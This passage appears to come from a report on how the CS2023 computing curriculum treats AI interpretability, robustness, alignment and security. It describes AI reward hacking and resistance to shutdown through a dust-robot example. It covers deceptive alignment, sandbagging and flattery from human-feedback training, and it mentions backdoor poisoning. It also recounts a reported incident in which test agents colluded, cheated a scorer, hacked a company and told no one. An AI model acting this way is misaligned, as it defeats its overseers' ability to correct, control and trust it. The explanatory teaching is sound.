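A student who can take an average can do this calculation, so difficulty is not a good reason to leave it out of the cores. Greater Washington Partnership's *Explore KSACs by Pathway*, another list of skills for students, includes explaining efforts to make complicated algorithms more explainable, such as Shapley values or LIME.

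### What the scores miss in a language model

These methods suit a spam filter, which takes in a short email and outputs one number. A large language model may take in thousands of words and write hundreds more, one at a time. A separate set of scores for each word it writes would be slow to calculate and very hard to read.

A deeper problem is that Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs. Any two filters that gave the four probabilities above would get the same scores, 0.4 and 0.2, even if one looked up words in a list and the other had learned something about how scammers write. The scores can't show which steps a model took to reach its answer, whether it had relevant knowledge it left out, or what it would do with a very different request.

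By 2025, much of the research on language models examined what happens inside them. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. Researchers can train a second network to translate these numbers into a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features match something a person can recognize, such as a city or a rhyme. Researchers can then turn a feature up or down to see whether the model's answer changes.

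In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A Shapley value might have shown that "Dallas" was important, but it could not have revealed the step through Texas, because that word was not in the question.

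The same researchers studied how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. Asking a chatbot to explain itself is therefore not a reliable form of interpretability. The newer methods are also far from complete, as the researchers reported a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

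The closest match in CS2023 is the KA Core item on visualizing learned features. Readers in 2023 probably thought of pictures of the shapes and textures that image networks respond to, but the item's wording is broad enough to include the newer work. An instructor can therefore teach current interpretability research under a KA Core topic, while LIME and Shapley values remain elective.

### What was available to teach in 2023

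The AI subcommittee could hardly have included robustness without material to teach. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro's guide is a good test of whether such material existed, because it came out in July 2023, six months before CS2023. The guide is part of the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a British reference work that educators use to develop courses.

The guide begins by distinguishing attacks according to whether the attacker knows a great deal, something or nothing about the model, and whether the attack happens during or after training. Adversarial examples are attacks on a trained model, while poisoning attacks corrupt the training data.

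One type of poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the attacker can use later. For example, someone might add photographs of strangers wearing yellow badges, labeled as employees, to the training data for an office door camera. The camera then works normally but lets in a burglar who wears a yellow badge. A test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the problem, because the attacker has kept the camera accurate on those. The AI chapter's required topics on cleaning data and testing models don't mention deliberate tampering with the data.

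The main ideas predated 2023. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers showed in 2004 how to fool spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to create adversarial examples for neural networks. The subcommittee therefore had about ten years of research to draw on, and a recent guide that organized it for teaching.

The comparison has limits because the CyBOK guide is for people studying security, and some of its mathematics would be too hard for many undergraduates. It lists robustness to distribution shift as a goal, but its main subject is attacks. It leaves interpretability to future extensions, so CS2023 offers students more on that subject.

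Lack of time doesn't explain the omission well either. Non-core topics use no core hours, and the AI chapter's elective lists are long enough to include the neural tangent kernel (a mathematical tool for studying how networks train) and artificial smell. There was room for a line on adversarial examples and distribution shift. The subcommittee may have expected the Security area to cover attacks, but distribution shift happens without an attacker. It may also have thought that "pitfalls" and "evaluation bias" were enough, which would be reasonable for experienced instructors but less helpful to new ones.

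NIST approved the next major reference, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), on 2 January 2024, about two weeks before ACM endorsed CS2023. It covers adversarial examples, poisoning, attacks on privacy, and prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make a language model ignore its instructions. The report came too late to influence the curriculum, but it confirms that the subject was well established by then. The 2025 edition added a section on the security of agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web.

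The newest version is a draft from 9 November 2026, which NIST (2026) describes as focusing on attacks against agents and which is open for comments until 18 December. The draft uses "SI", short for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". But *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) still classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Students who learned to ask the CyBOK guide's questions in 2023 could today ask the same ones about an agent that reads their email.

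## Alignment, loss of control and catastrophic risk in the published AI text

The AI chapter has no topic on alignment or catastrophic risk at any of its three levels. About a dozen entries are closely related, and some of them are required. An instructor who knows the subject could build a good lesson from these entries, but one who doesn't could teach them all without mentioning that an AI system might pursue the wrong goal.

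### The nearest entries

| Entry | Unit | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive, goal-based and utility-based agents | Fundamental Issues | CS Core |
| Autonomous, semi-autonomous and mixed-initiative agents | Fundamental Issues | CS Core |
| Underspecified or ill-posed problems | AI-SEP | CS Core, then KA Core |
| Unintended consequences | AI-ML | CS Core |
| Human autonomy and oversight | AI-SEP | CS Core, then KA Core |
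| Objective function | AI-ML | KA Core |
| Utility and decision making | Knowledge Representation | KA Core |
| Overview of reinforcement learning methods | AI-ML | KA Core |
| Learning from demonstration and inverse reinforcement learning | AI-ML | Non-core |
| Preferences and utility functions | Probabilistic Representation | Non-core |
| Philosophical issues | Fundamental Issues | Non-core |
| Liability, autonomous weapons, human oversight and control | Robotics | Non-core |

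The first row is the best starting point. A reflexive agent follows fixed rules, like a porch light that comes on when something moves. A goal-based agent looks for actions that lead to a particular result. A utility-based agent assigns a number to each possible result and picks the action with the highest expected number. Once students understand that somebody has to choose the numbers, they can ask what happens if that person chooses badly.

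There isn't much time for the question. If the unit's CS Core time were split evenly among its topics, the nature of agents would get 20 minutes. The kinds of agent are one of that topic's six parts, so they would get a little over three minutes.

The entry "Philosophical issues" is probably less relevant here than it sounds. The unit's learning outcomes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* mention the Turing test and the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about whether a machine that manipulates symbols understands them. Most instructors would therefore take the entry to be about whether machines can think. The entry on autonomous weapons is the only one in the table that plainly involves killing, and students cover it only if they take elective material on robotics.

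### A robot that covers its sensor

An example can connect several of these entries. A company builds a cleaning robot and puts a dust sensor in the room. The sensor reads 10 when the room is filthy and 0 when it finds no dust. The designers want a clean floor but can't measure that directly, so they set the robot's reward at 10 minus the reading.

| What the robot does | Dust left in the room | Sensor reading | Reward |
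|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cleans the floor | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Covers the sensor with a sock | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Cleaning leaves a little dust in the corners and scores 8, while covering the sensor with a sock scores 10, so a robot that maximizes its reward will cover the sensor. The robot is working correctly, but the task the designers wrote down differs from the one they had in mind. It would also get full marks on a test that used the same sensor.

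The designers could subtract 5 points for covering the sensor, which would make cleaning the better choice again. But the robot might then sweep the dust under the rug, where the sensor hardly detects it. If the sensor read 1, sweeping the dust there would score 9. Each penalty deters only a trick that somebody has thought of, so the robot can still use others.

The example also shows why greater ability can make the problem worse. Suppose the robot's arm is clumsy and covers the sensor only half the time. A failed attempt uses up its turn and scores 0, so the expected reward for trying is 0.5 × 10 = 5. That is less than the 8 it gets for cleaning the floor, so it cleans. If a better arm raises its success rate above 80%, covering the sensor becomes the better choice. The robot could behave well through months of testing and then change after an upgrade, even though nobody had changed its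 objective.

The same reward can also lead to loss of control. If the robot earns its reward every day, and its owner will remove the sock when she sees it, then locking her out of the room keeps the reward at 10. The reward gives the robot a reason to lock her out, and to disable an off switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of keeping people out. People who worry about catastrophic risk think very capable systems might resist correction for the same reason, whatever their goals.

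All of this fits under required headings. The robot is a utility-based agent, its designers had an ill-posed problem, the sock is an unintended consequence, and the owner provides human oversight. An instructor could cover the table in ten minutes and add the calculation with the clumsy arm for students who take the KA Core, which includes utility and decision making.

Even with a better reward, a system can learn a different goal from the one its training rewards. A robot trained only on gray dust might learn to remove anything gray, including a child's mitten, and its training scores would look the same as if it had learned to remove dust. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment. In a more worrying version, known as deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training to keep people from changing it, then behaves differently once it is in use. No entry in the chapter leads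 naturally to deceptive alignment.

### Working out a goal from behavior

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which behavior earns the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches someone act and looks for the reward that would make those actions sensible. This is attractive for alignment because people often find it easier to do a task than to write down everything they want from it.

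Goals are hard to infer from behavior because many goals can explain the same behavior. For example, a household robot sees Maria walk to the kitchen one night through the hall, although the living room is quicker. She may want to let the dog sleep in the living room, or to check the front door on her way. Or she may just want to get to the kitchen quickly and have taken the hall by mistake.

The robot can compare these explanations with Bayes' theorem, which is in the CS Core. It starts by treating them as equally likely and estimates how probable the hall route would be under each:

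| Possible goal | Probability before | Chance of taking the hall | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the dog sleep | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Check the front door | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Reach the kitchen quickly | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |

If Maria takes the hall every night for a month, the robot can practically rule out the last goal. The other two will each have a 50% probability, and another year of the same walk won't help it tell them apart, but a change in the situation will. If the dog spends a night at the vet and Maria still takes the hall, the probability that her goal is the front door rises to 90%. A robot can't watch her in every situation, though, and it may have seen nothing like the ones that matter most, such as a fire.

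Some of the ambiguity would remain even then. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best action unchanged, so the robot can't tell from behavior alone how much someone cares about a goal. It also has to assume something about how often people make mistakes. Maria might walk to the kitchen, forget why she came and go back to bed. If the robot assumes she never makes mistakes, it will conclude that she likes walking. In principle, someone who always makes the best choice for one goal behaves exactly like someone who always makes the worst choice for the opposite goal.

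The dust robot would have this problem too. If it watched its owner mop, it would see the sensor reading fall as the floor got cleaner. Both "she wants a clean floor" and "she wants a low reading" would fit everything it saw, and the second would still allow the sock.

In CS2023, inverse reinforcement learning shares one Non-core line with learning from demonstration, in which a program may copy the demonstrated behavior without inferring the reasons for it. An instructor could teach both as ways to train a robot arm without discussing how they relate to human goals.

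### What an instructor would have to add

Three important subjects remain out of reach unless the instructor brings them in from elsewhere.

One is training from human feedback, which developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices, often with this formula:

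probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developers then train the assistant to write answers with high scores. Suppose someone asks whether rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. Answer A tells him to throw it out, and answer B praises him for being thrifty and says the rice should be fine. If 60 out of 100 people prefer B, its score will be about 0.41 higher than A's. Because the score measures approval, training will push the assistant toward flattery.

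The KA Core introduces how large language models work and gives an overview of reinforcement learning, and both topics are closely related to this subject. But attention is the only mechanism the chapter lists there for language models, and a student could finish both topics without learning that human ratings shape what a chatbot writes.

Another missing subject is how to oversee a system more capable than its overseer. The curriculum requires "Human autonomy and oversight", which an instructor might reasonably teach as having a person approve each decision. That works if the person can recognize a bad decision. But a beginner watching two chess champions can't tell a blunder from a brilliant sacrifice, and someone who approves 5,000 lines of code in a morning probably hasn't read them. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security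 Institute (AISI), it is now typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another, so students would also need to consider who checks the monitoring agent.

The third subject is testing for dangerous capabilities. The chapter's evaluation topics cover how well a model performs its intended task, usually on average. A dangerous-capability test is meant to find the worst a model could do, such as breaking into a computer network, and one success in a hundred attempts may be enough to matter. A model might also do badly on the test on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how the organization, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release for the risk of catastrophic loss of control. An automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not holding back, and also caught many cases of cheating.

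Running such tests safely is a separate skill. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the institute gave agents internet access and some used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design.

### The July break-in and the December findings

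In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat on the test and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

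The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Much like the dust robot with its sock, they were pursuing a score and had largely stopped doing the task it was supposed to measure. The incident was also a failure of oversight. Basu (2026) recounts in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that the agents often recognized that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, but none of them alerted OpenAI.

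The incident illustrates how hard it is to infer a goal from behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarized OpenAI's first account as agents breaking in to steal solutions to the test. Some agents did want solutions, but the later investigation found that more were interested in the scorer. A break-in looks much the same with either motive. The investigators could tell the motives apart because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

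Their account covers almost nothing outside one week, and their agreement with OpenAI left out questions such as how well the company's safeguards worked. Basu says there was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and that those agents sometimes missed evidence or stated errors with great confidence. One incident can't show how common such behavior is, though The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies.

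Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring AI agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December 2026, reports what AISI found while testing advanced models before release. The institute tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable and found that many were weakening, some faster than it had expected. Taylor and colleagues also state that alignment "is not solved".

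Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, so these findings don't mean that the models were behaving worse. If a model misbehaves half as often but monitors miss most of what it does wrong, people will have trouble knowing that it has improved.

CS2023 came out two and a half years before the break-in, so it would be unfair to expect its AI subcommittee to have predicted it. Its required text on "Human autonomy and oversight" would help a graduate understand the break-in a little. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into checking models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. CS2023 mentions none of these under that heading, and a graduate who had learned only that people should stay in charge wouldn't know what oversight involves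 in practice.

### Why experts disagree about extinction

Some researchers think AI could cause human extinction, while others consider this too unlikely to deserve class time. Nobody can settle the question by counting past cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) tries to say how researchers should reason without them, and notes that alignment lacks the base-rate data and well-defined failure modes that safety engineers rely on elsewhere.

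A rough calculation shows how far apart two reasonable people can end up. Each estimates the probability of four steps, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI that is more capable than they are at most tasks | 90% | 50% |
| Some of it pursues goals that nobody intended | 50% | 20% |
| People fail to notice or stop it in time | 50% | 10% |
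| The result is extinction and not a smaller disaster | 40% | 10% |
| All four | 9% | 0.1% |

The first person's answer is 90 times the second's, although their estimates for any one step differ by at most a factor of five. Splitting the story into more steps also tends to lower the answer, and leaving out other routes to extinction, such as people using AI to start a war, makes it too low.

Much of the disagreement is about the third step. Optimists expect that failures will show up while they are still small and that engineers will fix them, as they have with aircraft and power stations. They also point out that AI systems depend on electricity, data centers and people, which gives people ways to intervene. Pessimists answer that a capable system might behave well until it no longer needed people's help, so the first serious failure could be one that people can't recover from.

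Pessimists can point out that in the July break-in, hundreds of agents worked together against an outside company and none of them told their developer. Optimists can point out that people discovered the break-in, investigated it and published the details, and that, according to Basu, OpenAI slowed its development of advanced models while it strengthened its safeguards.

People also disagree about who should have to prove what. *Epistemic Norms* proposes that a safety claim should need stronger evidence when a failure would be severe and irreversible. Under that rule, a developer couldn't dismiss even a small risk of extinction without giving reasons. A critic could reply that nobody can say how much evidence is enough if the failure can't be defined. Some critics also worry that classes on extinction will leave too little time for harms that are already happening, such as biased hiring software.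 That worry is reasonable, since AI-SEP has only three CS Core hours.

A course doesn't have to choose a side. Students could fill in the table themselves, compare answers with a neighbor and find out which step they disagree about.

### Whether broad headings are enough

There is a good case that CS2023's broad headings already have room for all of this. "Unintended consequences" and "human autonomy and oversight" clearly allow a lesson on alignment, and the AI subcommittee's instruction to keep up with current advances also supports this reading. A general heading such as "oversight" may also age better, since it does not need rewriting after an incident like the one in July. A list of alignment methods from 2023 would already look dated.

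The instruction to keep up with advances has generative networks and large language models as its examples, and both are techniques. Training from human feedback and new ways of monitoring agents are techniques too, so they fit the instruction. An instructor could follow it carefully and still leave out a debate about extinction, which isn't an advance in the same sense.

The opposing view is that a topic the curriculum doesn't name is not required, and that many instructors will skip it. Alignment is indeed not required, since no CS Core topic is about it. A department can teach "unintended consequences" entirely through biased data. This is the most natural choice because the same line of the chapter lists three kinds of bias just before it.

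The second half is a prediction about what instructors do, and the evidence for it is weaker. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) examined the requirements of 66 AI majors and 87 AI minors. More than a third of the majors and just under a quarter of the minors required a course on AI ethics. If most programs don't require a course even on ethics, which comes up repeatedly in CS2023, few probably require one on alignment. But these were AI programs, not ordinary computer science degrees, and the AI subcommittee prefers to see ethics taught alongside technical methods, so a program that followed its advice might have no separate ethics course to count.

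Muzny and colleagues also found no documentation of any university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. This is a problem for both views, because broad headings can't help much if departments don't consult them, and adding the word "alignment" wouldn't guarantee that anyone taught it.

CS2023 permits these topics, as its defenders say, but its critics are right that it doesn't require them. This matters most for instructors who trained before alignment became a common subject. A specialist who reads "ill-posed problems" may think at once of alignment. A database expert covering the AI course for a semester will probably think of a vague customer request, and she would find nothing in the chapter to suggest that she had missed something.

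## Misuse and AI security in the other knowledge areas

The AI chapter contains little about how criminals use AI. Its preamble mentions fake photographs and videos, and the KA Core of its introductory unit includes the single word "security", both without detail. Most of CS2023's recommendations on misuse are in the Security area, with related entries in the areas on society, interfaces, software, graphics and robots.

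*Computer Science Curricula 2023 (CS2023)*, a two-page paper for a conference panel (Aly, Becker and colleagues, 2024), explains the purpose of the Security area. Rajendra Raj, who led the area, writes there that graduates most of all need a security mindset, so that they build security into everything they make. Raj also wants them to produce systems that are "robust, safe, and secure", a phrase that also appears in the first paragraph of the Security chapter.

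### One required line on AI and attackers

The Security area's first unit has seven CS Core topics, and the last is AI's impact on security and privacy. This topic covers both using AI to strengthen defenses and dealing with attackers who can do more because of AI. The unit has one CS Core hour of its own, so an even split would give this topic a little under nine minutes.

The unit also draws on seven hours from other areas, but these probably don't add coverage of AI security. In the hours table, Kumar and colleagues list the areas that supply the Security area's shared hours, and AI is not one of them.

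When the guidelines came out, an instructor could have spent the nine minutes teaching about scam emails. People used to spot these by their bad spelling, but a chatbot can write them without spelling mistakes. That lesson is still useful, but attackers can do more now.

"Increased adversarial capabilities due to AI" suggests a human attacker with better tools, but in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the attackers were AI agents in OpenAI's own security test, and no criminal had told them to break in. A student who had learned only about people using AI might not think to protect a company from its own experiments.

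AI tools that search software for flaws affect both halves of the topic, because attackers and defenders can run the same search. Suppose a small company's booking software has 30 undiscovered flaws, and its programmers can fix two a week. They kept up easily when outsiders reported about one a week. Then somebody runs an AI tool over the code and reports all 30 in a weekend. The programmers now need 15 weeks to fix them, and in the meantime a thief with a similar tool could find any that remain.

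The programmers would do better to decide which flaws to fix first. If only three of the 30 would let a thief reach the salons' customer records, they could fix those in a week and a half. Finding flaws faster is therefore only part of a good defense, and a class would need time to discuss the rest.

Other CS Core topics help a little. The secure coding unit covers common flaws, such as buffer overflows, and a professional ethics topic includes ethical ways to disclose a vulnerability. But managing a security fix from start to finish appears only in a KA Core learning outcome, so a graduate may know several kinds of flaw without having planned a fix.

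The Security committee, like the AI subcommittee, writes that it is "imperative" for faculty to keep up with the latest advances. Instructors therefore have good reason to teach AI agents under this topic, though the guidelines provide no extra time for it.

### What a security specialist studies

The Security area has much more on AI in its KA Core:

| Entry | Security unit | Type and level |
|---|---|---|
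| AI's impact on security and privacy | Foundational Security | Topic, CS Core |
| Security and trust in AI systems | Foundational Security | Topic, KA Core |
| Security risks in building and operating AI systems | Foundational Security | Topic, KA Core |
| Malicious AI actors, such as identifying deepfakes | Society, Ethics, and the Profession | Topic, KA Core |
| AI-assisted malware detection | Secure Coding | Topic, KA Core |
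| Show how an adversary could use machine learning to weaken a system | Foundational Security | Outcome, KA Core |
| Show how a developer could use machine learning to strengthen one | Foundational Security | Outcome, KA Core |
| Evaluate and predict emergent behavior | Security Analysis, Design, and Engineering | Outcome, KA Core |

If instructors split each unit's time evenly, the four KA Core topics would take about two and a half of the Security area's 35 KA Core hours.

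The entry on trust is the most useful of these for AI safety. Its examples include:

- being fit for purpose
- ethical operating boundaries, or limits on what the system may do
- authoritative knowledge sources, such as a hospital's own drug list
- verified training data
- repeatable evaluation tests, which people can run again after changing the system
- attestation, or evidence that the system in use is the approved one
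- independent validation or certification.

The line then ends with "unintended consequences from: adverse effect", which looks like part of a sentence that somebody forgot to finish.

### Checking data for a smuggler's pictures

The tests in the AI chapter can't replace verified training data. Suppose a parcel company downloads 10,000 free X-ray images to train a model that spots lithium batteries. A smuggler has added 20 images of parcels that contain both a battery and a foil star, and has labeled them "no battery". The star becomes a backdoor, like the yellow badge that fooled the office camera.

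The company shuffles the images and holds back 2,000 for testing. About four of the smuggler's images end up in the test set with their false labels. When the model classifies these parcels as having no battery, the test counts its answers as correct.

An expert could check the labels by hand, but she would need to check many of them. If she picks 200 images at random, she has a 98% chance of missing any given false label. Her chance of missing all 20 is about 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so she has only a one-in-three chance of finding any. Checking 1,000 images raises that chance to 88%. It might take less work to find out who made the images before downloading them.

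Independent validation also helps, because the company's programmers want their model to pass and may stop looking for faults once the score is good. An outside tester with her own X-ray images would have less reason to stop. Her images would also lack the smuggler's false labels, but she would still miss the trick unless some of her parcels had foil stars.

### Risks, deepfakes and emergent behavior

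The entry on security risks in building and operating AI systems covers less security than its title suggests. Its four examples are algorithm bias, knowledge corpus bias, training corpus bias and copyright violation. These are real problems, but they can all occur without an attack. The entry doesn't mention poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples. An instructor could cover the entry by repeating the lesson on bias that every student has already had in the CS Core.

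The entry on malicious AI actors is the only topic in the Security area that names deepfakes. Its example is identifying them, which is harder than it sounds even with good software. Imagine that a newspaper receives 1,000 videos in a month and 10 are fake. Its detector is right 90% of the time on both real and fake videos:

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fake videos | 9 | 1 |
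| 990 real videos | 99 | 891 |

The detector flags 108 videos, and only nine are fake. An editor who trusted it would reject 99 real videos. Students can work this out with Bayes' theorem, which is in the CS Core, so a security instructor wouldn't need to teach new mathematics.

Emergent behavior arises when parts of a system interact, although nobody designed it. Suppose two hotels let software set their prices. Every day, the first hotel's program sets its price 5% below the second hotel's, and the second hotel's program sets its price 10% above the first's. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they raise prices by 4.5% a day (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045), so a $100 room costs about $241 after 20 days.

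A student could predict this with a calculator, but predicting what hundreds of AI agents will do is much harder, as the July break-in showed. The learning outcome covers both cases and is probably the closest the Security area comes to alignment. However, no topic in its unit deals with emergent behavior or AI, so an instructor would have to work out what to teach. The outcome is also only illustrative.

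### References that go only one way

The Security area's main entries on AI refer readers to the AI chapter. The two entries on trust and risks list AI-Introduction, AI-ML and AI-SEP under "See also", and the entry on malicious actors lists AI-Introduction and AI-ML.

The Security area refers readers to the AI chapter, but the AI chapter never refers them to Security, although it does refer them to the areas on algorithms, mathematics, data, interfaces, robots and society. An AI instructor could therefore follow every reference in the AI chapter without learning that the entry on verified training data exists.

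The references aren't always useful, either. The CS Core topic on AI and attackers refers to AI-SEP and two units on human-computer interaction. None of the three has a topic on attackers who use AI, and the two on interaction don't mention AI. An instructor who wanted help with the topic's nine minutes would have to look outside the guidelines.

### Oversight, well-being and robots

A search of four other areas for AI together with safety, reliability, alignment or autonomous systems finds a few more entries. The areas are Society, Ethics, and the Profession (SEP); Human-Computer Interaction; Software Engineering; and Specialized Platform Development, which includes robots. None has a topic on alignment. The most relevant entries are these, along with one from the graphics area:

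| Entry | Area | Level |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on well-being and on physical, emotional and economic safety | SEP | CS Core |
| AI in civic life, and why human oversight is crucial | SEP | CS Core |
| The role of AI in the ethics of design | Human-Computer Interaction | CS Core |
| Growth and control of AI | SEP | KA Core |
| Code assistants that use machine learning | Software Engineering | KA Core |
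| Safety and interaction considerations for robots | Specialized Platform Development | KA Core |
| Deepfakes and the ethical pitfalls of facial recognition | Graphics and Interactive Techniques | KA Core |
| Public safety around robots, and bias in their decisions | Specialized Platform Development | Non-core |
| Accountability for AI-generated outputs | Specialized Platform Development | Non-core |

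SEP's CS Core also has entries on how AI affects privacy and the environment. Its KA Core has entries on jobs and on large language models' use of other people's data.

The two CS Core entries from SEP are the most important in the table. Their unit, on social context, has three CS Core hours for four topics, or about 45 minutes each. Human oversight is therefore covered more fully here than in AI-SEP, where it is listed on one line with regulation and the law.

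The SEP entry on oversight is about civic life, and its examples include facial recognition, policing software and programs that distribute resources. A class might discuss a city that uses software to decide which families get public housing, and ask who can overrule it when it turns down a family by mistake. This is a good lesson, but an instructor could easily teach it without discussing an AI agent that runs on a company's own computers and does something nobody asked for.

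Software Engineering has a unit on reliability, but no topic in it mentions AI. The unit describes failures as the result of defects and says that engineers should aim for as few defects as possible. That approach suits a payroll program, but a trained model can misread an X-ray even when every line of its code is correct, so there may be no defect to remove. One elective topic in the unit, on monitoring software and sending alerts when something goes wrong, would suit AI better.

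The robot entries are also brief. The KA Core topic on safety is the last of eight and doesn't specify which dangers to consider. The elective entries are a little more concrete. One learning outcome is to assess the risks of robots in public places and propose safety measures, which could include a speed limit for delivery robots near a school.

The graphics area puts deepfakes under "bias in image processing", which is an odd place for them. A fake video of a mayor taking a bribe is harmful because somebody meant to deceive people, and it would be just as harmful if the software had no bias. The entry's level is also slightly unclear, because the unit lists it in the KA Core, but the summary table at the back of the official report also gives the unit one CS Core hour.

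### Good advice without a level

Kumar and colleagues end the report with a short chapter on generative AI that covers the knowledge areas one at a time. Its paragraph on security is more specific about misuse than most of the Security area's own topics. Attackers could use generative AI to launch more sophisticated attacks or write more dangerous malware, and defenders could use it to stop them. The paragraph also mentions phishing with AI, contests between an AI attacker and an AI defender, reverse engineering of AI models, and the security of AI systems themselves.

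The paragraph on networking includes a suggestion that AI could look for vulnerabilities in a network's settings and recommend countermeasures, so the task force was already thinking about AI that finds flaws. The task force also warns, in the paragraph on society, that deepfakes and misinformation will become more common and harder to identify. According to the paragraph on AI, generative models lack both guarantees of correctness and a kind of explanation that many applications need.

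None of this material has a level or hours, so departments don't have to teach it. The security paragraph would have provided good examples for the entry on risks, which instead lists copyright and three kinds of bias.

### Three graduates

Consider three students whose departments follow CS2023 exactly and teach no electives. Ana takes only the CS Core. Ben adds the 18 hours of the AI area's KA Core. Chloe takes everything Ben does and adds the 35 hours of the Security area's KA Core. By graduation, they have met the following:

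| Concern | Ana: CS Core | Ben adds: AI KA Core | Chloe also adds: Security KA Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Held-out tests, overfitting, evaluation bias; building systems that stay dependable despite errors and attackers | Cross-validation and more ways to measure errors | Verified training data, repeatable tests, independent validation |
| Interpretability | Why it matters to understand a model; explainability as a societal issue | Visualization of learned features; explainability as part of ethics | Nothing further |
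| Misuse | One topic on AI and attackers; fraud, malware and computer crime in general | The word "security" in a topic on AI's impact | Malicious AI actors, deepfakes, AI-assisted malware detection |
| Alignment | Ill-posed problems, unintended consequences, human oversight | Objective functions, utility, an overview of reinforcement learning | Ethical operating boundaries; possibly emergent behavior |

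Ana has learned more about robustness than the AI chapter alone would suggest. One of her required security topics is how to build systems that remain dependable despite errors, accidents or malicious adversaries, which is close to a definition of robustness. But the topic covers computer systems in general, so she would have to realize for herself that it applies to a trained model.

Suppose the parcel company hires each of them to build its battery detector. Ana tests hers on images she held back from training, and it scores very well. She also knows how to make a threat model, a description of who might attack a system and how, so she may well think of smugglers. But she'll probably imagine them hiding batteries or guessing passwords rather than tampering with the training data, because none of her required topics mentions that kind of attack.

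Ben uses cross-validation, but on the same 10,000 images, including the false labels, so his score is as misleading as Ana's. His one advantage is that he has learned to visualize the features inside a network. If he sees a star among them, he may wonder why it's there.

Chloe knows to ask where the images came from. She can check a sample of the labels, keep a test to repeat whenever the model changes, and ask someone outside the company to run another. She is the only one of the three whose courses taught her to look, but she might still miss the 20 images.

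The company would probably call Ben its AI specialist. He has spent 18 more hours on AI than Ana but has learned almost nothing more about misuse. He has also missed every item on verified data, independent validation and attestation, because CS2023 puts them in an area he didn't study.

Even Chloe has large gaps. The extra security hours add nothing on interpretability, and their listed topics do not explicitly include adversarial examples, distribution shift or training from human feedback.

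The suggested courses make Ben's situation more likely. None of the AI subcommittee's four proposed courses includes a unit from the Security area. The Security committee's general security course includes one hour of AI-SEP, but the course totals 66 hours, and the committee expects instructors to cut the list to fit a typical course. The committee's security engineering course has no AI unit.

A department could fix much of this without a new course. If time were split evenly among the entries, the Security area's entry on trust in AI systems would take about 47 minutes, and an AI instructor could teach it right after the lesson on test sets.

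## How the AI text changed from CS2013 through the drafts

CS2013, the previous edition of the guidelines, called its AI area "Intelligent Systems" and divided the core curriculum into two tiers. Departments had to include all of Tier 1 but could leave out up to a fifth of Tier 2. The *CS2013 final report* gives Intelligent Systems no Tier 1 hours and ten Tier 2 hours: four for search, three for knowledge representation, two for machine learning and one for fundamental issues. A fifth of Tier 2 was about 28 hours, so a department could drop all ten AI hours and still follow the guidelines.

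Eaton and Epstein treat Tier 1 as equivalent to the CS Core and Tier 2 as roughly equivalent to the KA Core. On that basis, required AI teaching rose from zero to 16 hours. This slightly overstates the increase, because CS2013 required departments to teach at least four-fifths of Tier 2, while CS2023 lets them skip the AI area's KA Core entirely. Many departments that followed CS2013 probably taught most of the ten Tier 2 hours on AI.

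Neither tier of CS2013 had any AI hours for ethics. ACM's *AI*, a copy of the 2013 text on the task force's website, has only one entry on the subject, the elective topic "Philosophical and ethical issues". None of the learning outcomes in that topic's unit mentions ethics. The text has nothing on bias, fairness, privacy or explainability, even in its units on robotics and advanced machine learning. CS2013 had a separate area on social issues and professional practice, so students could learn about ethics elsewhere in the degree.

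### From one required hour to three

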